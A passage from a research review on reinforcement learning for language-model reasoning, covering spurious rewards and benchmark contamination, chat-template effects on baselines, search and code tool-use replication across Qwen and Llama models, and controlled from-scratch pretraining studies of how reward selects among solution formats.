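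Chen and colleagues, who also saw gains in Llama and QwQ models, argue that their training questions were uncontaminated. But the test can still be contaminated, because the model stored the test answers during pretraining. An update made on one question changes parameters that the model uses for every question, so practice on new problems can make it better at finishing its responses, boxing its answers or choosing its most likely continuation, all of which can help it produce a stored answer. The training questions may hardly matter, since *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that random rewards improved an OLMo-2 model in some runs even when the "questions" were random tokens. Measuring how much of the gain is memory therefore requires new test questions.

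### Starting scores that were too low

If the untrained model's score is measured too low, training can seem to add an ability the model already had. Chandak and colleagues found that, in quite a few of the seven papers they examined, the trained model scored below a properly measured untrained one. They admit that the comparison isn't always fair, because some of Alibaba's official scores come from prompts with worked examples. But they argue that training which supposedly improves reasoning should at least beat an improvement that requires no training.

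*Reasoning or Memorization?* identifies a likely cause. Alibaba's chat template wraps each question in markers that present it as a user's message, but the base models had not been trained on such conversations. These are the untrained models' MATH-500 scores with and without the template:

| Model | With template | Without template |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 50.6% | 72.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.0% | 67.6% |
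| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 38.8% | 43.6% |

The first figure is close to the 49.4% baseline Shao and colleagues used to measure their gains. Their random-reward run ended slightly below the untrained model's score without the template. Even training with correct rewards beat that score by only about six points, compared with 29 points over their baseline.

In Shao and colleagues' experiments, prompts with very different scores before training led to similar scores afterwards. This suggests that removing the template would raise the model's score less after training than before it, which would shrink the gain.

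The template also makes it harder for the model to recall answers. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B produced the right answer 53.6% of the time without the template but only 20.2% with it. The low starting score and the contamination may therefore be connected, with the template making it harder for the model to use what it knew, including remembered questions and answers, and training on almost any reward partly undoing this.

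### A control with known training data

Ettinger and colleagues, who developed Olmo 3, could run a cleaner test because they knew what was in the model's training data. They removed overlaps between that data and the questions used for reinforcement learning and testing. They also wrote simple prompts, which they had found worked much better than standard templates for a model that had just finished mid-training. They then trained Olmo 3 Base with random rewards, following Shao and colleagues' procedure. Its scores stayed flat or fell on every benchmark.

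Olmo 3's developers take the failure of random rewards to improve the model as evidence that they had removed the test questions from its training data. The result fits the contamination account, but it also fits others. The simpler prompts left fewer formatting problems for training to fix, and several Llama and OLMo2 models also failed to benefit from random rewards. Olmo 3's mid-training included many mathematics problems with Python solutions, but this was evidently not enough to make random rewards work. The developers don't report how often the model wrote code in this run, so it's unclear whether it had a tendency to write code that the rewards could strengthen.

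### What contamination can explain

No experiment measures how much of the gain came from memory, but a few results give a rough idea. Random rewards added 10.2 points on AIME24, while no spurious reward added more than 4.5 on AIME25, which the model can't have seen. The gain was therefore less than half as large on the unseen exam, although with 30 questions per exam the difference is only about two questions. Yan and colleagues' selective intervention reversed 19 of 128 newly correct answers, or 15%. This probably underestimates the share that came from memory, because it counts only answers that depended on 50 neurons in one layer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce more than half of the MATH-500 questions, so memory could in principle have contributed to the whole 21-point gain.

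Contamination therefore probably explains a large part, and possibly most, of the gain on MATH-500 and AIME24. A more exact figure would be misleading because the template affects both memory and formatting. Shao and colleagues have moved somewhat closer to their critics' view. In the February 2026 abstract of *Spurious Rewards*, they write that large gains from random rewards can occur without reflecting "genuine capability improvements". Researchers still disagree about whether training mainly brought out remembered answers or useful habits.

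Remembered answers alone don't explain the rise in code, because a model can state an answer without writing a program. Contamination would increase code only if the remembered solutions were themselves programs. Some may be, but incorrect rewards worked just as well on MATH-500 when code was banned, so whatever the model retrieved there did not have to be in Python. Counting the programs a model writes for new problems, before and after training on random rewards, would help test this. If code became equally common on new problems, the model would have a general habit of writing it. If code became common only on old tests, the programs would more likely be part of what the model remembered.

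Contamination also affects some of the evidence from models with a working interpreter. ToRL's accuracies on AIME24 and MATH500 may be too high, because its model had probably seen many of the questions. But leaked answers can't easily explain why its comparison run without an interpreter scored about 14 points lower on AIME24, since both runs started from the same base model. They also can't easily explain why ZeroTIR's model wrote 25 times as many programs after training with an interpreter as after training without one.

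## Do tool-use strategies replicate across model families and sizes?

ToRL, ZeroTIR and the other early projects with a working tool all used Qwen2.5 models. Two research groups gave Llama models the same tools and rewards as Qwen models, and the Llama models also learned to use the tools. The two families ended up close together in most of these comparisons, while some Qwen models differed more from each other. Whether a model can already write a tool call in the required format seems to matter most. There is less evidence about strategy because many of the experiments measured only how often the final answer was right.

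### What would a fair replication look like?

A fair comparison of two models would use the same tool, prompt, tool-call format, training questions, reward, algorithm and number of steps. It would measure accuracy, count tool calls before and after training, and record what the model used them for. Accuracy alone isn't enough because a model that searches three times can be as accurate as one that remembers the answer.

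Model families that remember different facts may receive different rewards even when they use the same search tool, if its documents are incomplete. Most of the search experiments below use a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, checked it against the supporting documents for three sets of multi-step questions and found 295,331 documents missing. For 3,321 of their 9,000 training questions, no search could find all the evidence. Their Qwen3-8B model still answered 1,697 of those questions correctly at least once, presumably from memory, and the reward then reinforced whatever searching came before the answer. Adding the missing documents raised scores by 2 to 6 points, more than the differences between the four training algorithms they compared.

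### Llama and Qwen with a search engine

In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained the base and Instruct versions of Llama-3.2-3B and two sizes of Qwen2.5 to answer factual questions with a search engine, without a cold start. They told the model in the prompt that it could search any number of times by putting a query between search tags, and the software returned three Wikipedia passages for each query. The reward was 1 if the final answer exactly matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise, with no bonus for searching. If the model wrote neither a query nor an answer, the software inserted a sentence telling it to rethink.

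These are average scores on seven sets of questions. The first column of scores comes from models trained on the same questions without search.

| Starting model | Trained without search | With search, PPO | With search, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B base | 22.9% | 29.2% | 29.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B base | 25.1% | 30.5% | 32.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 22.4% | 32.7% | 36.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 29.4% | 32.2% | 26.3% |
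| Qwen2.5-7B base | 27.6% | 37.3% | |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 27.1% | 38.4% | |

The result for base models replicates well. Under PPO, search added 6.3 points for the Qwen 3B base model and 5.4 for the Llama base model. The Instruct models finished within half a point of each other under PPO, although Llama gained less because it was already better without search. Under GRPO, the Llama Instruct model's reward collapsed, and it finished 10 points behind Qwen's. Testing only Instruct models under GRPO might have suggested that Llama was bad at learning to search.

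Small gaps in this table mean little. The Qwen2.5-7B base model trained with PPO scores 37.3% in the main results but 43.1% in an appendix, perhaps because the settings changed. That difference is larger than most of the gaps between the two families.

An implementation detail can affect results more than the choice of model family. Jin, Zeng and colleagues normally excluded retrieved passages from the training loss, as Li and colleagues did with program output in ToRL. Including the passages lowered the Llama base model's score from 30.5% to 14.7%, well below its score without search. The Qwen 3B base model's score fell only from 30.3% to 26.2%, still above its score without search.

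#### Did the two families learn the same strategy?

Jin, Zeng and colleagues report no search counts for these runs, before or after training. The best clue to how often the models searched at the start comes from a separate run of the Llama base model on one set of questions. For the first 100 steps, its responses got shorter and its reward barely rose. Between steps 100 and 130, length and reward jumped. The researchers attribute the jump to the model learning to search, since retrieved passages make a response longer.

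The long wait followed by a sudden rise fits the selection rule's prediction for a useful behaviour that starts out rare. If the researchers are right, search in this Llama model was closer to emergent in the strong sense than code was in ToRL, whose model often wrote code from the start. But length is an indirect measure, and the prompt had explained the tool.

The scores on different kinds of question give another clue. Three of the seven sets ask for a single fact, and the other four require the model to combine several. These are the averages under PPO, calculated from the published scores:

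| Starting model | Single-fact questions | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B base | 40.5% | 20.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 40.8% | 26.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B base | 47.6% | 17.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 43.8% | 23.6% |

In both families, the Instruct model did 6 points better than the base model on multi-step questions but had little or no advantage on single-fact questions. The base models may have learned to search once and then answer, which is usually enough for a single fact. The Llama base model's results on Bamboogle, a set of 125 two-step questions that are hard to answer with one search, fit this explanation. It did slightly worse with search (10.5%) than without it (14.6%). Only counting the models' searches could confirm the explanation, though.

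It is also hard to say which family searched better before training, because the order depended on the prompt. With IRCoT, a prompting method that alternates reasoning and retrieval, the untrained Llama Instruct model scored 30.1% and the Qwen 3B Instruct model scored 18.1%. With Search-o1, another prompting method, Llama scored 12.3% and Qwen 25.5%. A prior for tool use therefore has to be stated for a particular model and prompt, not as a single value for a family. Llama's 30.1% is also only about 2 points below what its Instruct model reached after training with PPO, so the right prompt could produce much of its final performance without that training.

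### How often do the models use the tools?

*Learning When Not to Act* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) did count tool calls. The study gave a search engine and a Python interpreter to three Instruct models, two from Qwen and one from Llama. The table compares two approaches, prompting the models to use the tools and training them with GRPO. The knowledge scores are F1 scores, which give partial credit for an answer that overlaps with the correct one.

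| Model and task | Calls per question, prompted | Calls per question, trained | Score without tools | Score with tools, prompted | Score with tools, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, mathematics | 0.62 | 1.13 | 41.8 | 37.0 | 51.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 0.70 | 0.96 | 52.6 | 45.5 | 60.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 0.85 | 1.11 | 38.5 | 36.1 | 49.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, knowledge | 1.49 | 2.54 | 8.6 | 13.0 | 36.3 |
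| Qwen2.5-7B, knowledge | 2.54 | 2.87 | 12.2 | 11.2 | 46.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, knowledge | 2.80 | 3.04 | 20.6 | 28.2 | 48.7 |

After training, all three models made about one tool call per mathematics question and two and a half to three per knowledge question. Their call counts had differed more before training, especially on the knowledge questions. How often a trained model uses tools therefore seems to depend more on the task than on the model family, at least for these Instruct models. The counts combine searches and programs, so they don't show whether the models used the same tool for the same purpose.

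Before training, the tools lowered every model's mathematics score, so the selection rule would predict less tool use after training, not more. A cold start might explain this. Chen, Tang and colleagues begin their own training method with 10,000 example transcripts, but it isn't clear whether the GRPO models in the table also had them. The reward also included a penalty of −1 for badly formatted responses, which could have made tool calls more reliable.

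They tested their own method on Qwen2.5-7B without the examples. The model made about as many calls as it did with them, 2.03 against 1.99 on a set of knowledge questions and 1.12 against 1.03 on MATH. But its score fell from 54.1 to 32.7 on the knowledge questions and from 90.0 to 75.4 on MATH, so two models can call a tool equally often and still differ greatly in how well they use it.

The quality of the tool also affects how often a model uses it. In *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained one base model, Qwen2.5-7B, with the same reward but different search engines. When the engine returned random passages, the model quickly learned not to search. With a weak engine that matched keywords, it searched more and more often, apparently to make up for poor results. With a better engine that matched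 meaning, it made a moderate number of searches. In contrast, the code reasoning of Qwen2.5-Math at first became more common under every reward Shao and colleagues tried.

### Can the model already write a tool call?

A search engine can't respond to a query that the model has put in the wrong place. Jin, Yoon and colleagues therefore tested a reward for format as well as correctness. With a weight λ between 0 and 1, the reward was:

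- 1 for a right answer in the right format
- 1 − λ for a right answer in the wrong format
- λ for a wrong answer in the right format
- 0 for a wrong answer in the wrong format.

The format check required the tags to be complete and in a permitted order. It did not require a search, so a response that reasoned and then answered from memory could pass. The table gives average scores on the same seven sets of questions:

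| Qwen2.5 model | PPO, answer only | PPO, with format | GRPO, answer only | GRPO, with format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B base | 30.3% | 38.9% | 31.2% | 38.2% |
| 3B Instruct | 32.5% | 33.4% | 33.6% | 31.9% |
| 7B base | 43.1% | 43.4% | 35.0% | 42.0% |
| 7B Instruct | 38.5% | 37.0% | 39.6% | 37.8% |
| 14B base | 47.9% | 45.9% | 46.2% | 49.1% |
| 14B Instruct | 43.3% | 45.6% | 44.6% | 47.1% |

The format reward added 4 points on average for the base models and almost nothing for the Instruct models. The researchers chose the best of four values of λ for each size, which slightly favours the format reward, but that can't explain why base models benefited so much more. Instruct models were already trained to follow format instructions.

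Under PPO, the format reward helped the 3B base model a great deal and the 7B one hardly at all. But under GRPO the 7B model gained 7 points from it, so the benefit depends on the algorithm as well as the model's size.

Under PPO, the 3B model improved most on multi-step questions. Its score rose from 8.8% to 32.3% on Bamboogle, but only from 40.6% to 42.8% on Natural Questions, a set of single-fact questions. Perhaps the model could already do one search and needed the extra reward to learn to chain several. With the format reward, every base model also outscored the Instruct model of the same size, so whatever the base models lacked at the start was not hard to teach.

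#### Familiar and unfamiliar formats

Zhao and colleagues changed the format itself. One version used the search tags from Search-R1. The other used Hermes, which expresses tool calls in JSON, a structured data format, and which matches the format in the Instruct models' post-training. All the models below trained with a reward for correct final answers:

| Model | Hermes | Search tags |
|---|---|---|
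| Qwen3-8B | 49.5% | 42.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 45.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | Training failed | 45.5% |

The two post-trained models did 6 to 7 points better with the format they already knew. The base model couldn't reliably write JSON, and training failed with all three methods the researchers tried for teaching it Hermes. It did better with simple tags than either post-trained model did.

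In the five successful runs, the models averaged between 1.7 and 2.1 searches per question, so the format affected answer quality more than it affected the number of searches. The advantage of Hermes was less consistent when Zhao and colleagues used three other training methods, which reward or compare individual search steps. Across all four methods and both post-trained models, Hermes did better in six of eight comparisons.

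These results suggest that giving every model the same tags may not make a replication fair, because some models may be more familiar with the format than others. A Llama model that has to write tool calls in Qwen's usual format would start at a disadvantage unrelated to its ability to search. A better comparison would test each model in both a shared format and its own.

#### Models trained to reason

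Training on reasoning doesn't necessarily help a model learn to use tools. Jin, Yoon and colleagues compared general Qwen2.5 base models with models of the same size that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. They used the same reward for both, including the format part.

| Size and algorithm | General base model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, PPO | 43.4% | 34.4% |
| 7B, GRPO | 42.0% | 10.0% |
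| 14B, PPO | 45.9% | 43.2% |
| 14B, GRPO | 49.1% | 32.1% |

The researchers also tracked search calls. The general 7B model started searching sooner than the 7B reasoning model, which rarely searched early in training and so had few successful searches for the reward to reinforce. With PPO the reasoning model slowly learned to search, but with GRPO its training collapsed. The researchers attribute this to the model's weakness at following instructions. Both 14B models learned to search, and the researchers suspect that the general one wrote better queries.

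DeepSeek built its 7B reasoning model from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its 14B one from the general Qwen2.5-14B. The mathematical training could explain some of the difference at 7B, but not the 17-point gap at 14B under GRPO. All four models come from the Qwen family, yet under GRPO they differ more than the Qwen and Llama base models did in Search-R1. Chen, Liu and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem with code when they started from a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

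### Does size change the strategy?

Larger models generally get more answers right. Jin, Yoon and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters using GRPO. Accuracy on Bamboogle rose with each increase in size, but by less each time. The researchers suggest that knowledge stored in a large model matters less when the model can look things up. They don't report search counts by size, so this experiment doesn't show whether the larger models searched differently.

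In *ReSearch*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tracked how often four Qwen2.5 models searched during training, using the base and Instruct versions at 7B and 32B. They trained the models with GRPO, rewarding overlap with the correct answer and giving 0.1 for a correctly formatted response whose answer was completely wrong. The average number of searches rose throughout training in all four models, so the direction of change replicated across a more than fourfold difference in size.

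The 32B models took a different route at first. Their own text, not counting retrieved passages, got shorter for about 20 steps and began growing again after about step 60. The *ReSearch* team suggests that these models knew more and initially wrote long answers from memory, then came to rely on searches. These are the final exact-match scores, averaged over four sets of multi-step questions:

| Model | Base | Instruct |
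|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.5% | 39.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 40.5% | 43.7% |

The larger models led by only 3 to 5 points and trailed on one of the four sets. Here the Instruct models did better than the base models, the reverse of what Jin, Yoon and colleagues found with their format reward. Instruction tuning therefore doesn't seem to have a consistent effect on the final score across the two projects, which used different training questions and rewards.

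#### Which commands does a model keep?

The most detailed evidence about strategy comes from a study of a different tool, the Unix terminal. In *CODESCOUT*, Sutawika, Soni and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models to read a bug report and find the code that needed to change. The models explored the files with ordinary terminal commands, then submitted a list of files, modules and functions. The reward measured how well the list matched the code changed in the real fix.

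At first, both the 4B and 14B models used a wide range of commands. After about 200 steps, the 14B model relied almost entirely on ripgrep, which searches the text of many files at once, and sed, which can print selected lines from a file. The 4B model narrowed its range less and mainly used ripgrep, sed, cat, find and xargs.

It's tempting to conclude that larger models settle on simpler strategies, but the two runs differed in much more than size:

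| | 4B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A later Instruct version | The original Qwen3-14B, with thinking turned off |
| Training steps | 200 | 300 |
| Responses per step | 64 | 128 |
| Turns allowed | 6 | 4 |
| Extra reward | None | 1 for finishing in exactly 4 turns |

By step 200, the 14B model had produced about 25,600 responses, twice as many as the 4B model did in its whole run. With more training, the 4B model might have dropped more commands too. The tighter turn limit may also have favoured commands that find a lot at once. Since the 14B model's reward included a bonus for taking exactly four turns, its number of turns isn't evidence of a strategy it found for itself.

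The narrowing itself replicated, and it resembles the concentration on one strategy per question that Huang and colleagues predict for GRPO. The 14B model was only slightly better than the 4B model at finding the right functions in a standard set of 500 bugs, with F1 scores of 40.3 and 36.8. On a harder set they were nearly equal, at 28.7 and 29.0. Using fewer commands did not clearly help or hurt.

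#### When a model is too small to start

Sutawika and colleagues' smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, began with an F1 score of 0.3 for finding functions. They judged this too low for reinforcement learning, so they first trained the model on 4,000 successful transcripts from their 14B model. That raised the score to 23.0, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 28.2. This result doesn't show whether reward alone would lead a model of this size to the same strategy, because the small model had already copied the strategy of the larger one.

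A model can score near zero on a task it is able to do. GPT-5 scored only 3.2 for finding files in the same set-up because it often used up its turns without submitting an answer. When the researchers added a reminder to submit, it scored 78.2. A similar problem may partly explain the 1.7B model's low score. Size probably matters most near the point where a small model produces too few successful attempts to learn from. Even there, a simpler format or a reminder might partly make up for having fewer parameters.

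### Family, size or earlier training?

The best-supported explanation is familiarity with the format. Zhao and colleagues started from the same weights, changed the format and saw differences of 6 to 7 points. No comparison between families or sizes isolates a single factor as well, because Llama and Qwen differ in pretraining data, architecture and post-training, and even two sizes of Qwen may have had different post-training.

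Instruction tuning makes it easier to start using a tool, but its effect on the final result varies with the reward and the algorithm. Jin, Zeng and colleagues found that Instruct models started with higher rewards and learned faster, but the base models mostly caught up. This would make sense if instruction tuning mainly makes a model more likely to write a tool call correctly before reinforcement learning begins.

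The concentration on Qwen limits these conclusions. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 come from the same developer, and DeepSeek's 7B and 14B reasoning models are modified Qwen models, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among unrelated models would be. Researchers who develop a method mainly on Qwen may also choose prompts and learning rates that suit it, and other families may do worse for that reason. Llama's collapse under GRPO in Search-R1 could be an example, since PPO trained the same model without trouble.

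The two comparisons that include Llama also don't show how often a Llama base model uses a tool before training, or how that changes under reward alone. Jin, Zeng and colleagues trained base models but didn't count their searches, while Chen, Tang and colleagues counted tool calls but trained only Instruct models, possibly after a cold start.

The gap matters most for code. Llama models learned to search when the prompt explained how, but a model's initial tendency to search may be very different from its tendency to write code. In Shao and colleagues' experiments without a tool, Llama models wrote no code unless told to, unlike Qwen2.5-Math. Repeating ToRL with a Llama base model would show whether an interpreter and a reward for correct answers can overcome that difference. The prompt would need to ask for programs in a format the model already writes, and the researchers would need to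 count the programs from the first training step.

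## What do models trained on fully known data show?

When researchers choose all of a small model's training data, they find that reinforcement learning mostly selects among the kinds of solution in that data. It usually settles on the most accurate kind, with clear exceptions. Reward can also teach a model to combine skills into longer solutions than it has seen, but only if the model already gets some of these longer solutions right occasionally.

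Researchers can't tell from Qwen and Llama how much of this comes from earlier training data, because the developers haven't published that data and the two families differ in too many other ways. To isolate the effect of one source of text, researchers need models that differ only in that source. In practice this means training from scratch, which few academic groups can afford to do with large models.

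### Three sources of solutions

Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, trained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters on mixtures of public data. Nearly all the mixtures contained mathematical documents and code. To these the researchers added different amounts of three sets of solved problems:

| Data set | Size | Model that wrote the solutions | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
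| TinyGSM | 12.3 million | GPT-3.5 | A Python function that always has the same name |
| OpenMathInstruct1 | 1.8 million | Mixtral-8x7B | Python between special tags |
| OpenMathInstruct2 | 14 million | Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | Prose |

The two code formats are easy to recognise, so the researchers could count how often a model used each one. They classed everything else as prose. They then trained the models, mostly with PPO, by rewarding correct answers to grade-school word problems from GSM8K.

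The code in this experiment falls between tool-integrated reasoning and code reasoning. The grading software ran the programs to get their answers, but the model never saw the results. A TinyGSM solution doesn't state a numerical answer, so the reward presumably depended on running it too. The model therefore didn't have to do the arithmetic itself, which Shao and colleagues' models had to do, but it couldn't read an error message or continue from an output, which ToRL's models could.

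### Which format wins?

A 150M model trained on all three sets started out using all three formats, but within the first epoch of reinforcement learning (one pass through the training questions), it switched almost entirely to TinyGSM programs. Its pass@1, the share of questions it answered correctly with a single response, rose fastest during this switch. Its pass@64, the share for which at least one of 64 responses was correct, fell slightly by the end of training. The model had become more reliable but less varied, so it could fail on questions it would have solved only in another format.

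TinyGSM's format may have become dominant because it was the most common at the start or because it was the most accurate. Zhao and colleagues could separate these explanations with a model trained on TinyGSM and four passes through OpenMathInstruct1. At first, 62% of its responses used the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% used TinyGSM's, but TinyGSM's still became dominant within the first epoch.

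The selection rule predicts this win for the more accurate format. The prior of 28% was also high enough for the reward to take effect quickly, because about two of the eight responses per question would be in the TinyGSM format.

The result from the next mixture contradicts the simple version of the rule. The researchers doubled the number of passes over the OpenMathInstruct1 data to eight. The model started with similar shares of the two formats, and its TinyGSM answers were again more accurate, but it converged on OpenMathInstruct1. It finished less accurate than the first model, and its accuracy declined further near the end of training. When trained with GRPO, the model for each mixture converged on the same format as before, so luck in the early steps is a less likely explanation.

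Zhao and colleagues call this a failure mode of reinforcement learning but don't identify its cause. One possible cause is memorisation. OpenMathInstruct1 was generated from the training questions of GSM8K and MATH, and after eight passes the model may have memorised many of the solutions. Because the reward came from GSM8K's training questions, the OpenMathInstruct1 format could have been more accurate during training, even though it was less accurate on the test questions. Measuring both formats on the training questions would test this explanation.

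In most of the other runs with 150M models, the most accurate format became dominant. Chen and colleagues, whose theory predicts this outcome, also found it in number puzzles, long arithmetic and difficult mathematics problems. They measured how well a reasoning pattern worked by giving the model the start of a response in that pattern and having it continue. This compares patterns more directly than sorting finished responses by format, because a model may use different formats for easy and hard questions.

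#### A case where the rule works cleanly

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) removed most of these complications by using a single artificial task. The models had to determine the parity of a string of bits, which is whether the number of 1s is odd or even. Some solutions in the training data worked through the bits one at a time, and the others gave only the answer.

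When 25% of the solutions in the training data were long, the trained model wrote long solutions 25% of the time and got them right. Its short answers were guesses that were right half the time. Its most likely response was short, so when it always gave that response, its accuracy stayed near 50%, even after millions of examples. Reinforcement learning then raised its accuracy to 100% with very little further training, and its responses became long.

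One of their algorithms retrains the model only on its own correct responses. All the long solutions are correct, but only half the short ones are, so the odds of a long solution double in each round. A format that starts at 0.1% therefore needs about ten rounds to reach half of all responses. For a simplified model, Tsilivis and colleagues prove that the number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of the initial odds against the long format.

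Starting reinforcement learning too early could make responses longer without making them correct. A behaviour can become more common before the model has learned to do it well, which is a reason to measure tool calls and accuracy separately.

### The larger model preferred prose

Zhao and colleagues also trained a 1B model on the mixture of all three sets. Reinforcement learning had moved the 150M model trained on this mixture to TinyGSM programs, but it moved the 1B model to prose. Prose had been the 1B model's rarest format before reinforcement learning and was less accurate than its TinyGSM programs, so neither starting frequency nor starting accuracy predicts this result.

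The 1B model also shifted to prose solutions when its pretraining data included TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct2 but not OpenMathInstruct1. With TinyGSM and four passes through OpenMathInstruct1, it ended up using the OpenMathInstruct1 code format, whereas the 150M model had used TinyGSM's.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model was better able to answer in prose, while the smaller one relied on simple, predictable programs. Since the larger model's prose answers were less accurate than its code at the start, this explanation works only if its prose improved faster than its code during training. The selection rule doesn't predict such a change. A similar change seems to have happened in Qwen2.5-Math-7B under correct rewards.

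The reversal makes it risky to predict a model's use of code from its training data alone. Both sizes were trained on the same programs, and the grader ran those programs for both, but only the smaller model came to rely on them.

### How much came from the earlier data?

To test whether reward could improve a model within one format, the researchers varied the number of passes over TinyGSM in the pretraining of 150M models from one to eight. Models with more passes were more accurate after reinforcement learning, and the model with eight passes also gained the most from it, reaching almost 60% on GSM8K. But its pass@64 hardly improved during reinforcement learning. The extra passes had widened the range of questions the model could solve, and the reward made it solve them more consistently.

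One model had been trained only on TinyGSM. Reinforcement learning still improved its accuracy, and also made its programs follow TinyGSM's conventions more closely. For example, the model more often copied the question into a comment at the top of the function, and it came to use a single style of quotation mark. These habits don't affect what a program computes, so reward can strengthen features that merely accompany correct answers.

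The 1B models give a clearer idea of the relative sizes of the two effects. These are their scores on MATH-500 before and after reinforcement learning on GSM8K questions:

| Solved problems in pretraining | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 4.8% | 9.6% |
| TinyGSM and four passes of OpenMathInstruct1 | 8.6% | 12.6% |
| TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct2 | 33.4% | 43.6% |
| All three sets | 33.4% | 43.8% |

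Adding OpenMathInstruct2 to TinyGSM raised the score by almost 29 points before reinforcement learning. It also roughly doubled the gain from reinforcement learning, from 4.8 points to 10.2. OpenMathInstruct2 includes problems modelled on MATH, which gives it an advantage on this test. Even so, the choice of earlier training data affected the score much more here than reinforcement learning did.

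In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a 1B model from scratch on 50 billion tokens of public data, then tried two ways of making reinforcement learning more effective on MATH. Increasing the model to 4B parameters raised its scores before and after reinforcement learning, but did not increase the gain from it. Keeping the model at 1B and adding 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics and reasoning made the gain substantially larger.

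### Reward doesn't always leave one format

The KL penalty discourages a model from moving away from its starting probabilities. Raising it to ten times the usual strength preserved some variety in the 150M model trained on all three sets. The model still wrote mostly TinyGSM programs but continued to write some prose. Its pass@1 ended up about the same, and its pass@64 no longer fell. Removing the penalty made little difference compared with the usual setting.

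The algorithm also mattered. Under GRPO, the model converged on the TinyGSM format even with the stronger penalty. Expert Iteration, which fine-tunes a model on its own correct answers, shifted the formats only slightly, probably because each round restarted from the original base model. It was also less effective, and the model with eight passes through TinyGSM stayed below 45% after three rounds.

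The questions may matter more than any of these settings. GSM8K problems are all fairly similar, so one format can be best for nearly all of them. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) uses a task with two types of problem and a different best strategy for each. The model had to carry out a series of arithmetic steps in the first type and recover an unknown starting number from the result in the second. It could work forwards or backwards through the steps on either type, but forwards was much easier on the first and backwards on the second.

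They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on forward solutions, backward solutions or a random mixture, then used reinforcement learning on longer problems. These are the accuracies on the longer problems:

| Strategies in the examples | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Forward only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% |

The model with both strategies learned to use the right one for each problem, mostly within about 40 steps. When the researchers made 75% or 90% of the training problems suited to forward reasoning, it used forward reasoning about that often. Counting only how often it used each strategy would have suggested a general preference for forward reasoning. The models with only one strategy never learned the other.

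This isn't a fully controlled experiment because the starting model's pretraining data is undisclosed. The researchers replaced ordinary numbers with arbitrary symbols to limit how much the model could rely on arithmetic it already knew. The result suggests that a model trained on varied tasks could learn to use code for some questions and prose for others, provided it already had some experience of both.

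### How much earlier exposure does reward need?

In all these experiments, the model had already seen complete solutions in the format that won. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) tested whether reward could extend a skill the model had seen only in its simplest form. The study trained 100-million-parameter models from scratch on 10 billion tokens of synthetic word problems.

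A program generated each problem from a graph of quantities that depended on one another. The number of arithmetic operations set the difficulty. A template turned the graph into a story about, for example, animals in zoos or schools in cities, so two different stories could require exactly the same reasoning. A solution counted as correct only if every step and the final answer matched the graph, which ruled out lucky guesses. None of the solutions used code or tools.

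In the main exposure test, pretraining included zoo problems with two to 20 operations. School problems had only two operations and made up 0%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the pretraining data. Reinforcement learning then used equal numbers of zoo and school problems at every difficulty. With 0% or 0.1% school problems in pretraining, the model didn't learn to solve the harder ones. With 1%, it learned to solve even those with 20 operations. Sufficient exposure raised pass@128 by up to 60 points.

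The 1% figure isn't a general threshold, because the content of the examples matters too. In another experiment, only 0.1% of the pretraining data concerned schools, but those problems ranged from two to 20 operations. Reinforcement learning on zoo problems alone then substantially improved the model's performance on school problems. That small proportion was therefore enough when it included complete, difficult solutions, but not when the examples were all very simple.

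#### Knowing the parts may not be enough

Zhang and colleagues recommend covering basic skills in pretraining and letting reinforcement learning combine them. Their school problems were a favourable case, though, because the model had already learned from the zoo problems to chain many operations and was applying that reasoning to a new subject.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested models that had no such examples of the combination they needed. The task had two operations on a five-digit string: moving the first digit to the end, and adding three to the first digit. Qu fine-tuned three small public models until they could do each operation almost perfectly. Some models also saw 100 or 300 examples that mixed the two. All of them then received the same GRPO training on sequences of two to four operations. The table gives their accuracy before and after it:

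| Mixed examples | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% |
| 100 | 6.4% → 45.2% | 4.6% → 31.1% | 54.8% → 97.9% |
| 300 | 75.1% → 98.8% | 19.2% → 86.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% |

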